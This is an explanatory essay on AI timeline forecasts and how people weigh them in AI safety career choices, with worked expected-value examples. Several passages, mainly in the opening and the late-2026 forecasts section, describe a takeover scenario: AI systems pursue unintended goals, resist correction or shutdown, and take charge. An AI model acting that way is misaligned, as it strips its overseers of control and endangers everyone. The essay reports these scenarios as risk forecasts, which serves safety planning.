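# How forecasts of advanced AI shape careers and research in AI safety

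## What AI timelines are and how they have changed

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Part of it concerns people who misuse AI. Much of the rest concerns loss of control, where AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one way people fear this could happen, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI, progress speeds up sharply, and people become less able to understand and control the results. The report also notes that other observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

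Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all employ people to do this work, and some people have worked for several of them. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's introduction in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), then headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Another nonprofit, METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk from loss of control as one of its aims.

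An AI timeline is a person's belief about when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Anyone planning a career in AI safety has to form one. A timeline works best as a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many years, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is.

### What is supposed to arrive

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Forecasters define it differently, and stricter definitions tend to give later dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more detailed definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human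 labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. A system that matched top experts but exceeded the cost limit would therefore meet only the AI Futures Project's definition.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but once they reach the mist they can't agree on whether they are inside. He thinks we have already reached the mist. For planning, he prefers to ask about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. These could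 easily arrive years apart, so the term is no more precise than AGI, but it is useful for decisions because most people in the field want their work to have an effect before that point.

### How to read a distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI early, publishes his full probability distribution for when it will arrive. Ord reproduces the version current in March 2026, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 50% chance by 2030, his median. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

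The peak comes before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. AI can't arrive much sooner than next year, but it could easily arrive decades late. Ord also gives probabilities by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that works only if AI arrives then would still fail about two times in three.

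The same figures show how a median can move later even if the forecaster learns nothing except that the AI has not arrived yet. If it has not arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo would have to drop the 28% he put on the current term, leaving 72%. Half of that is 36%, just above the 35% he put on the following term, so his median would move from 2030 to about the start of 2033.

Wide ranges like his are normal. Epoch AI, a research group, collected the leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% range at least 50 years wide. The public rarely hears about these ranges. Many news outlets treated *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, and Ord expects some people to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

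### How the forecasts moved

Predictions of human-level AI have moved in both directions for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, but by 1999 had changed the date to 2040. It also reports that in about 2000, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050.

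After that, forecasts mostly moved earlier. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and revise forecasts, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a chart by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Ord reprints. Only five years of that drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 40 are due to forecasters changing their minds. Katja Grace and colleagues found a smaller shift among thousands of researchers who had presented work at the main AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the expected wait shrank by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

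The meaning of "short" and "long" timelines has also changed, so it depends on when the terms were used. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed that even "long" timelines are now short by earlier standards. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30. Many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. At the short end, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people could come by 2026 or 2027, and would almost certainly come by 2030.

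Forecasts have also reversed direction. Metaculus has a separate question, with a lower bar, about a "weakly general" AI system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* recorded a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the one from early 2020. By December 2024 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026, and by July 2026 it was September 2027. Some of that delay is expected, because a median tends to move later as time passes without the event. On the stricter question about the first "general AI system", the median moved earlier during 2026. The Longterm Wiki's saved copies of that page show a median of April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 on 15 March. By July the median on Metaculus was November 2030.

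Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, then earlier again. A few years ago his median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's calendar roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo regarded 2027 as an early case. At the start of 2026 his median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median forward to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their dates for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the distribution in Ord's essay was out of date within weeks.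 They said the changes were mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected.

Such dates can come from simple arithmetic, but they depend heavily on how useful AI is judged to be today. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2. He estimated that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives spring 2028. But a METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, a figure METR itself considers too low. If the starting uplift is 1.1, the same calculation takes 38 months and gives autumn 2029, about a year and a half later. The update blends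 this method with two others and then adjusts the result by judgement, so its published dates don't rest on this calculation alone.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 some prominent forecasts became shorter still. Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals are in charge on Earth, and that a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (quoted in full in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). This is a forecast of risk and does not give a median year for AGI. A person can consistently call the risk high and still think a takeover will probably not happen within those three years.

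In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) reported that Christiano described the previous three to six months as extremely alarming. His view changed partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Other new forecasts come from the same group of podcasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher with much longer timelines. Patel gave his own forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, spoke to Patel in August. Earlier that year, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt had raised his probability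 that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

| Forecaster and date | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, to Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence: AI much better than people at almost everything, if developers do not slow down | About a 1 in 3 chance within a year |
| Christiano, to Patel, November 2026 | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% over the next year |
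| Kokotajlo, to Patel, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
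| Greenblatt, to Patel, August 2026 | AI that beats all humans on the job | Median about 2033 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI: able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI by the institute's strict test | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

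Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how likely AI is to greatly accelerate its own development with a fixed stock of computer chips. Better AI could find ways to get more out of the same chips, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not produce an enormous acceleration, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give that a high probability.

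The panel's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, which puts the overall median somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people.) The experts also answered in the spring, before the mathematics that impressed Christiano, and one of their short-range forecasts already looks too low. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That is a reason to suspect that the panel underrated the pace of progress in software, though it is little evidence about all the other non-physical occupations.

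The short forecasts are also not fully independent of one another. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that he was already shortening his own timelines and that Christiano's interview added to this. Deference can be sensible, but forecasts that have influenced one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

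### How to tell whether a forecast changed a decision

People's own accounts are the most direct evidence of how timelines affect their decisions. Ord recalls that he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's future, because AGI might be too close for the book to matter. After it came out, he believed for a while that there was no time to write another. He now thinks he overrated that argument, and his advice on planning reflects the change. Accounts like this can link a particular belief to a particular decision, which statistics can't. But they depend on memory and on people knowing their own motives, and people may cite timelines partly because the field considers them a respectable reason. It is also easy to infer a connection that nobody stated. Gibbs reported that Christiano warned of a loss of control "in the very near term" when he joined the board of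 OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, but he might have joined even if his forecast had been twice as long.

Correlations between belief and career choice cover more people. They can show whether those who expect AGI soon are more likely to, say, work at an AI company or skip a doctorate. The data usually come from surveys, such as a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. But a job can also shape what someone believes. The AI Futures Project mentions researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. They may have joined the companies because of that expectation, or picked it up from colleagues there. Surveys of safety researchers also miss anyone who decided that AGI was a century off and became a doctor instead. And individual cases can run against the expected pattern. Erdil, whose median is 2040, works at Google DeepMind, while Kokotajlo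 works at a small forecasting project.

A third approach is to track what people do after forecasts change. A jump in applications to safety programmes in the months after timelines shorten sharply would be consistent with the forecasts having influenced applicants. But the developments that change forecasts can also influence people directly. When the AI Futures Project explained its shorter timelines in April 2026, it pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. A programmer who used such a tool every day could decide to work on AI without ever having seen a forecast.

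Visible progress of this sort is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it both shortens timelines and changes careers. A more ordinary explanation is that AI companies may pay better than the alternatives. Some people would also work on these problems whenever they expected AGI to arrive, because the problems are interesting. And when funders and companies create more jobs, more people will fill them, including people with no firm view on when AGI will come.

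Periods when forecasts moved later are a better test of whether people respond to forecasts or to AI products. If a respected forecast moves later while products keep improving, only people who follow the forecast would be likely to relax their plans. Kokotajlo's forecast allowed such a test when it moved from 2027 towards 2030, but he is only one forecaster, and by April 2026 his dates were already moving earlier again.

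## How to include a timeline in a career decision

Someone choosing between a job in AI safety and two more years of study can't know which will turn out better, partly because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. But they can compare how the two plans would do on average. They divide the future into periods in which AI might arrive, estimate how much good each plan would do if it arrived in each one, multiply every estimate by the probability of its period, and add up the results:

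Value of a plan = sum over all periods t of P(t) × L(t) × A(plan, t)

P(t) is the probability that AI arrives in period t, which the person takes from their timeline. L(t) is leverage, or how much good a given amount of work does if AI arrives then. A(plan, t) is how much the person would get done in time under the plan, counting quality as well as hours.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) combines L and A into one quantity, the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a given time. For career decisions it helps to separate them, because L depends mostly on the state of the world and A depends on the person. Only P(t) is a forecast of when AI will arrive, so two people with the same P(t) can still reach opposite decisions.

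### Kidd's three dates

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (Kidd, 2023) gives a simple version of this calculation. Kidd noticed that many newcomers came to expect AGI soon and immediately abandoned their other plans for research that could be useful before it arrived, often without the experience to contribute much. He suggested that they write down their probabilities for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, they write the plan they would follow if they were certain of it and estimate how much that plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They then multiply each estimate by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result.

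This differs from the full formula in one way that can change the answer: it scores each plan only for the date that the plan suits best. Suppose someone gives the three dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and estimates the impact of three plans as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Impact if AGI comes in 2027 | In 2032 | In 2042 | Weighted score, own date only | Weighted score, all dates |
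|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start safety work now | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Take a master's degree first | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Take a PhD and become an academic | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The PhD comes first if each plan is judged only on its own date, but last if each is judged on all three, because it does so little good if AGI comes early. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. Kidd partly allows for this. The "~" in his title means "roughly", and he suggests that people blend their three plans or, if they dislike risk, choose one that does some good at every date. He also warns them against adjusting their probabilities to justify a plan they already prefer.

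Several commenters objected to the inputs. One, who put most of the probability within five years of 2023, thought the three dates would lead people to make useless plans, and asked why Kidd hadn't chosen 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that his dates were a good default spread given opinion in the community, and that anyone could use others. Another commenter thought people overestimate how long they need to train, because a few newcomers, mostly with a machine learning background, had made useful contributions within their first year, and several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. A third said aspiring researchers underrate what they could do quickly outside research, for example in governance or outreach. If these commenters are right, many people assign too low a value to starting work now.

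Kidd also asked readers to imagine the whole field following his method. One commenter replied that if it sent everyone to do PhDs, the field would produce less research in the meantime, though the published papers might attract more academics. The formula can account for this if each person estimates the effect of adding one more worker to the field as it will actually be. But the right answer then changes as other people act on it. If most newcomers choose PhDs, people who can start immediately become scarcer and so more valuable. The size of the field also matters, since, as a commenter pointed out, one researcher among 300 seems more useful than one among 1,500.

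Another objection concerned motivation. Suppose a person would have eight times as much impact if AGI came late, but thinks early arrival is seven times as likely. Planning for late arrival then has slightly higher expected impact, so the person would spend years preparing for a future they consider improbable. The commenter thought this dissonance could be counterproductive. Because the margin is only eight to seven, even a small loss of motivation would make planning for early arrival the better choice.

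### The cost of finishing late

If a project's benefits all come at once, the discount for early AI is the probability that AI arrives first. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord calculates this discount for a book. He allows about five years between planning a book and its effect on readers, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, the same book would keep a little under half.

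In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that losing 20% or 50% of a five-year project's value matters little if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. He adds that people dread feeling like a "chump" when AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that this feeling wouldn't show that the decision was wrong when they made it.

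Training is harder to evaluate because its benefits are spread over the years after it ends. Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a rough estimate in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that AGI, as the site defined it, had already arrived. If work after AGI is worthless, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91 of its value, or 45%. The training would then have to slightly more than double a person's impact to be worth the delay.

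This understates the loss from starting late in one respect. It gives the late starter full credit whenever AGI comes after January 2029, even if it comes that spring and leaves only a few months to work. But as Lawsen points out, PhD students do research while they study, and work after AGI probably isn't worthless, so less is lost by doing a PhD than by doing no work for six years. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, also objected in the comments that Lawsen had assumed every year of work before AGI is equally valuable, which in the formula means setting L to the same number throughout.

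### Levin's master's degree

Trevor Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, shows how much depends on that assumption. In his example, a person chooses between a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and an entry-level policy job starting in January 2027. They achieve nothing while studying, but after graduation the degree raises their yearly impact by 40% until the end of 2036, when the rest of their CV matters more and the effect disappears. Their yearly impact is otherwise constant.

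Suppose first that the person treats the median forecast, the end of 2033, as a deadline. Starting work immediately gives seven years of work before AI arrives. Taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven, so the two options tie.

Levin then spreads the probability over four-year periods, and the degree comes out slightly ahead, but this depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast gives probabilities of 28%, 35% and 13% for three successive presidential terms, and 24% for later. If, for simplicity, we assume AI would arrive at the start of 2028, 2031 or 2035 in those three terms, the person who starts work in 2027 would work for one, four or eight years before it arrives, or ten by the end of 2036 if it comes later. The graduate would do the equivalent of 0, 2.8, 8.4 or 11.2 years of work. Weighted by probability, that is 5.1 years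 for the job and 4.8 for the degree, so the job comes out ahead on these earlier dates.

Levin next changes what the periods measure. He thinks people shouldn't plan around the arrival of some AI capability, because important decisions about AI will be made both before and after it. Some people have probably made theirs already. Others will decide how to handle an AI that could cause human extinction and, if humanity survives, how to use AI to improve civilisation. Levin therefore asks what share of the important decisions falls in each period, which he calls decision importance. These shares replace P(t) in the formula. A becomes the work a person does during the period, since a decision made in 2034 can still matter if AI has automated its own research by 2031.

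The shares come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Levin largely defers to. Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If the importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it comes after 2034. By contrast, Levin takes Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of AI research to be March 2031.

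| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start work in 2027 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 60 |
| Take the degree first | 0 | 35 | 28 | 63 |
| Start work in 2027, with early work counted three times | 45 | 25 | 20 | 90 |
| Take the degree first, with early work counted three times | 0 | 35 | 28 | 63 |

The years after 2036 don't affect the comparison because the degree makes no difference by then. With decision importance alone, the degree scores 63 and starting work now scores 60. Levin then adds leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036. His main reasons are that fewer people are working on the problem now and that they can aim their efforts more precisely. He counts work after 2036 a third as heavily as work in 2029–2036. With these weights, starting work now scores 90 and the degree scores 63.

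Levin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". Once he rescales the weights to add up to 100%, about 44% of the weight falls before 2029, 24% in 2029–2032, 19% in 2033–2036 and 13% after 2036.

### How much depends on the weight of early work

The factor of three determines the outcome, but it is the least reliable number in the example. Levin adapted his weights from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The survey question differed slightly from his, and he says the weights may be completely wrong. The topic is also personal for him, since he is on a four-year leave from his own master's degree and probably won't go back.

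The job is the better option if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later work, a threshold well below three. The person who studies gives up 15 points of work before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, which is 18, so the options tie at 18/15, or 1.2. Nobody has measured the actual ratio of early to later value. The arguments for a high or a low ratio are about how AI safety will develop over decades, and they don't settle whether it is 1.1 or 1.3.

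Some of Levin's simplifications favour the job. His 15% covers all decisions before 2029, including any that people make before either option begins in January 2027. If a quarter of the 15 points fell before 2027, the two options would tie at a weight of 1.6. The degree's benefits might also last beyond 2036. But at Levin's own weights, the job still comes out ahead with either change. The degree would have to double the person's yearly impact, instead of raising it by 40%, to tie with starting work.

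### When slower preparation wins

A first-year university student published a similar calculation in 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. The student compares a sprint into technical safety research with staying in university, building foundations and perhaps helping the field to grow. The student assumes that short and medium timelines are equally likely, and assigns the sprint 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. The slower path gets 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. The expected impact is therefore 3.5 for the sprint and 25 for the slower path. With these estimates, the slower path is better even for someone 80% sure of short timelines, and the sprint is better only above about 91%.

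The student says the numbers are made up, and the answer depends on the 50, which means the slower path is 25 times as good as the sprint if timelines are medium. Levin's degree, by comparison, makes each year of work only 1.4 times as good. With a factor of 1.4, the slower path would achieve 2.8 instead of 50, and would win only if the chance of short timelines were below 14%. If short and medium timelines were equally likely, it would need a factor of 3.5 to match the sprint.

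So before arguing about timelines, a person should ask whether their preparation could plausibly multiply their impact by 25, or even by 3.5. Two years of coursework probably doesn't usually do that, but building something that recruits other people might. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But Giving What We Can succeeded, and the estimate for a new project has to include the chance that it fails.

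### Why people with the same forecast can choose differently

Delaney thinks that staff at leading AI companies and in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. An official can already influence a decision made next year, while a student mostly can't but will be more capable in ten years.

In a May 2026 podcast with Qureshi, Todd makes a similar point about recent graduates and senior officials, and concludes that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* describes his advice as asking when a person's own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive. The questions are connected, because a peak that comes after AI has taken over the work is of little use.

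Levin assumes in his example that the person is fully effective from the first day of the job, but Lawsen notes that people who skip a PhD often spend their first couple of years learning the basics. If someone would achieve less than 40% of their later yearly impact in 2027 and 2028, they would give up fewer than 18 points by studying, even with early work counted three times, and the degree would be the better choice. With the same forecast and weights, the job would be better for an experienced civil servant who could be useful at once.

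This is also why Ord, in the interview with Wiblin, wants the field to cover every plausible timeframe while individuals specialise. Somebody with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years can take it, as long as others are preparing for AI to arrive in two years.

### Plans that can change

All these calculations assume a person sticks to one plan, though people can change course as evidence comes in. One of Kidd's commenters therefore proposed comparing policies instead of plans. For example, a person might follow the early plan until 2027 and switch to the next one if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

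Levin's comparison leaves out the option of starting work in 2027 and taking the degree in 2029–2030 if it still seems worthwhile. If importance is again spread evenly within each period, the person earns 15 points before 2029, none while studying, and 1.4 times the remaining 32.5 points, or 45.5, afterwards. The total is 60.5, slightly below the 63 for taking the degree immediately. If early work counts three times as much, the total is 90.5, against 63. Postponing the degree therefore lowers the total only slightly if early work is no more important than later work, and raises it substantially if early work matters much more. It also gives the person two more years of evidence before deciding. They may still prefer to study now if they would lose a scholarship by waiting, or if no policy office will hire them without the degree.

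Delaney's general argument for this order is that people who plan for AI to arrive early will still have time to change their plans if it takes longer, while people who plan for it to arrive late may have no time if it comes early. But some work, such as building a community, takes years of continuous effort and can't start at the last minute. Lawsen notes that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which favours starting one. But if a person's timeline shortens because AGI has just arrived, dropping out is too late to help. He wasn't sure which consideration was stronger.

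Being able to change plans helps only if a person learns something in the meantime. Another of Kidd's commenters pointed out that people who imagine being certain of a date have no reason to choose a plan that produces evidence. Someone certain that AGI will come in 2042 has no reason to take a job to learn how fast AI is improving. In reality the date is uncertain, so what they learn could be part of the job's value. A few months of research would also show a student whether they are good at it before they commit to a PhD.

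A rule for when to stop exploring is harder to find. One commenter, whose median forecast put advanced AI 15 years away, tried a mathematical rule of spending about the first 37% of the available time on exploration, which gave five or six years. But only about three of those years remained if the commenter's earlier work as a software engineer counted as exploration, and less than one if a computer science degree counted too.

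### Planning around an earlier date

Some people skip the table and plan around a single date earlier than their median, which gives early arrival extra weight without a separate estimate of leverage. Delaney suggests the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving, but admits that this is very simplistic. In Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, that date is around the start of 2029. Like planning around a median, this shortcut leaves out anything a plan would achieve if AI arrived after the chosen date.

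In *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023), Buck Shlegeris planned his career at Redwood Research by assuming four more years of "midgame" followed by three years of "endgame". In the midgame, AI is a mainstream interest but AGI isn't imminent. In the endgame, companies are knowingly building models that will soon transform the world. Four years was shorter than his median estimate for the midgame, and three was about what he expected for the endgame.

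Shlegeris then asked how much of his career's value he would lose if he died at the end of the midgame. He had assumed that most of his impact would come before then, but he grew less sure, because someone who had spent four years on a single safety problem might be the person an AI company wanted to hire in the endgame. He decided to put about 70% of his effort into succeeding in the midgame, about 20% into learning things with no immediate use, and a little into preparing his endgame plans. He compared his pace to that of a first-year university student, for whom each month is about 2% of the degree.

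A colleague at Redwood reviewed the plan at what would have been the start of the third year of university. By then, the colleague's median forecast for the arrival of clearly transformative models was only about four years away, both because time had passed and because their timeline had shortened. Redwood had also moved from exploratory research to making simple safety methods work, and was talking to AI companies much more. The colleague still liked the advice to feel less rushed, but was less sure that people new to the field should think of themselves as first-year students.

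## Whether to plan for early or late arrival

Levin's example favoured the job because he counted work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in the eight years after it. Two people with the same forecast can disagree about that weight, and will then plan for different dates. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked readers of an online forum what, apart from probability, should push people towards planning for early or late arrival. His own timelines were getting shorter at the time. He suggested one consideration himself, which was that safety may be more neglected if AI comes soon, so each person's work could do more good.

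### Why early arrival might deserve extra weight

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that if a problem is so poorly understood that its difficulty could lie anywhere within several factors of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work on it. Going from 100 person-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so an extra person-year is worth 100 times as much in the smaller field. If AI arrives early, the total will be smaller, because researchers will have had fewer years to work and governments less time to take an interest.

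The near future is also easier to predict. Someone planning for AI in 2028 can make a good guess at which companies will build it, which methods they will use and who will be US president. An answer to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a copy of Kokotajlo's question on the forum LessWrong, added that some people who worried about safety already worked at the likely companies. If AI took longer, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it instead.

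Planning for early arrival leaves time to change course, as Delaney argued, and can also produce work that is still useful if AI takes longer. US regulation, safety rules at the leading companies and research into what happens inside AI models would all help at either date. Recruiting school pupils would achieve little if AI came in two years, and so would running for local office in the hope of reaching national office later. But research on today's AI systems could become irrelevant if AI took longer and developers switched to very different methods in the meantime.

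### Five hundred people and two dates

A toy example from 2023 shows how strongly timing alone can favour planning for early arrival. A planner directs 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on AI safety. AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal odds, and the planner wants the same total effort to go into preparing for each case.

If AI hasn't arrived by 2033, all 500 people will spend the next ten years on the 2043 case, which gives it 5,000 person-years. Work on the 2033 case has to happen before 2033, and the group has only 5,000 person-years available before then. The two cases therefore get equal work only if all 500 people spend the whole first decade on the 2033 case. If they split that decade evenly, the 2033 case would end up with 2,500 person-years and the 2043 case with 7,500.

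Other dates and odds give less extreme answers. If the later date were 2038, the group would spend three quarters of the first decade on the earlier case, and each case would get 3,750 person-years. If the later date were 2043 and AI had a 30% chance of arriving in 2033, matching effort to the odds would mean spending 60% of that decade on the earlier case.

Equal effort on early and late arrival is only a rule of thumb, since the planner's aim is to reduce risk. But if returns to effort are logarithmic and the two cases are otherwise alike, equal effort also reduces risk the most.

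### How growth changes the answer

The example assumes that the field never grows. Suppose 100 of the 500 people spend the first decade recruiting and training others. The earlier case then gets 4,000 person-years instead of 5,000. With logarithmic returns, the later case needs 25% more to make up for this, or 6,250 person-years. That takes 125 extra people throughout the second decade, so each recruiter needs to add only 1.25 people in ten years. If they can add more than that, putting everyone on the earlier case is a mistake.

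Growth that would happen anyway strengthens the argument for early work. If 2,000 people will work on safety in the second decade whatever the first 500 do, the later case will get 20,000 person-years. The earlier case can get at most 5,000, so an extra hour on it is worth four times as much. Each recruiter would now have to add five people to justify the switch. Growth weakens the argument for early work only to the extent that today's work causes the growth.

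Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled each extreme. He compared work for AI that came "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work for AI that came "later", in the 50 years after that. His inputs were the medians of estimates he collected from colleagues at the institute.

His first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. It multiplies three ratios:

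Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 means his colleagues thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later. The 1.5 reflects how much better they could judge what would be useful if it came soon. The 10 means the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. On these estimates, work focused on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work focused on late arrival.

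The second model assumes that existing work attracts new work, so the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher until AI arrives, so the later problem's extra decades no longer reduce the value of working on it now. The value of new work depends instead on how much work each problem has already received, because the same effort is a larger percentage of a smaller total. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. The ratio of early to later value is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes later-focused work about one and a half times as valuable.

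Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned weakly towards more early-focused work. But his inputs varied widely. Estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and at 1.4 the first model also favours later work. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the 50 years after would replace the 0.22 with 1. With the other inputs unchanged, both models would then favour early work, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1 respectively. The other inputs have probably changed too, so these ratios show only how much the old conclusion depended on early arrival being unlikely.

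### What people can do with more time

A year earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) had recommended leaving most research on specific risks until later. He compared planners to nearsighted people, who can't see distant things clearly. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that such early research was worth less than a tenth as much as research done later.

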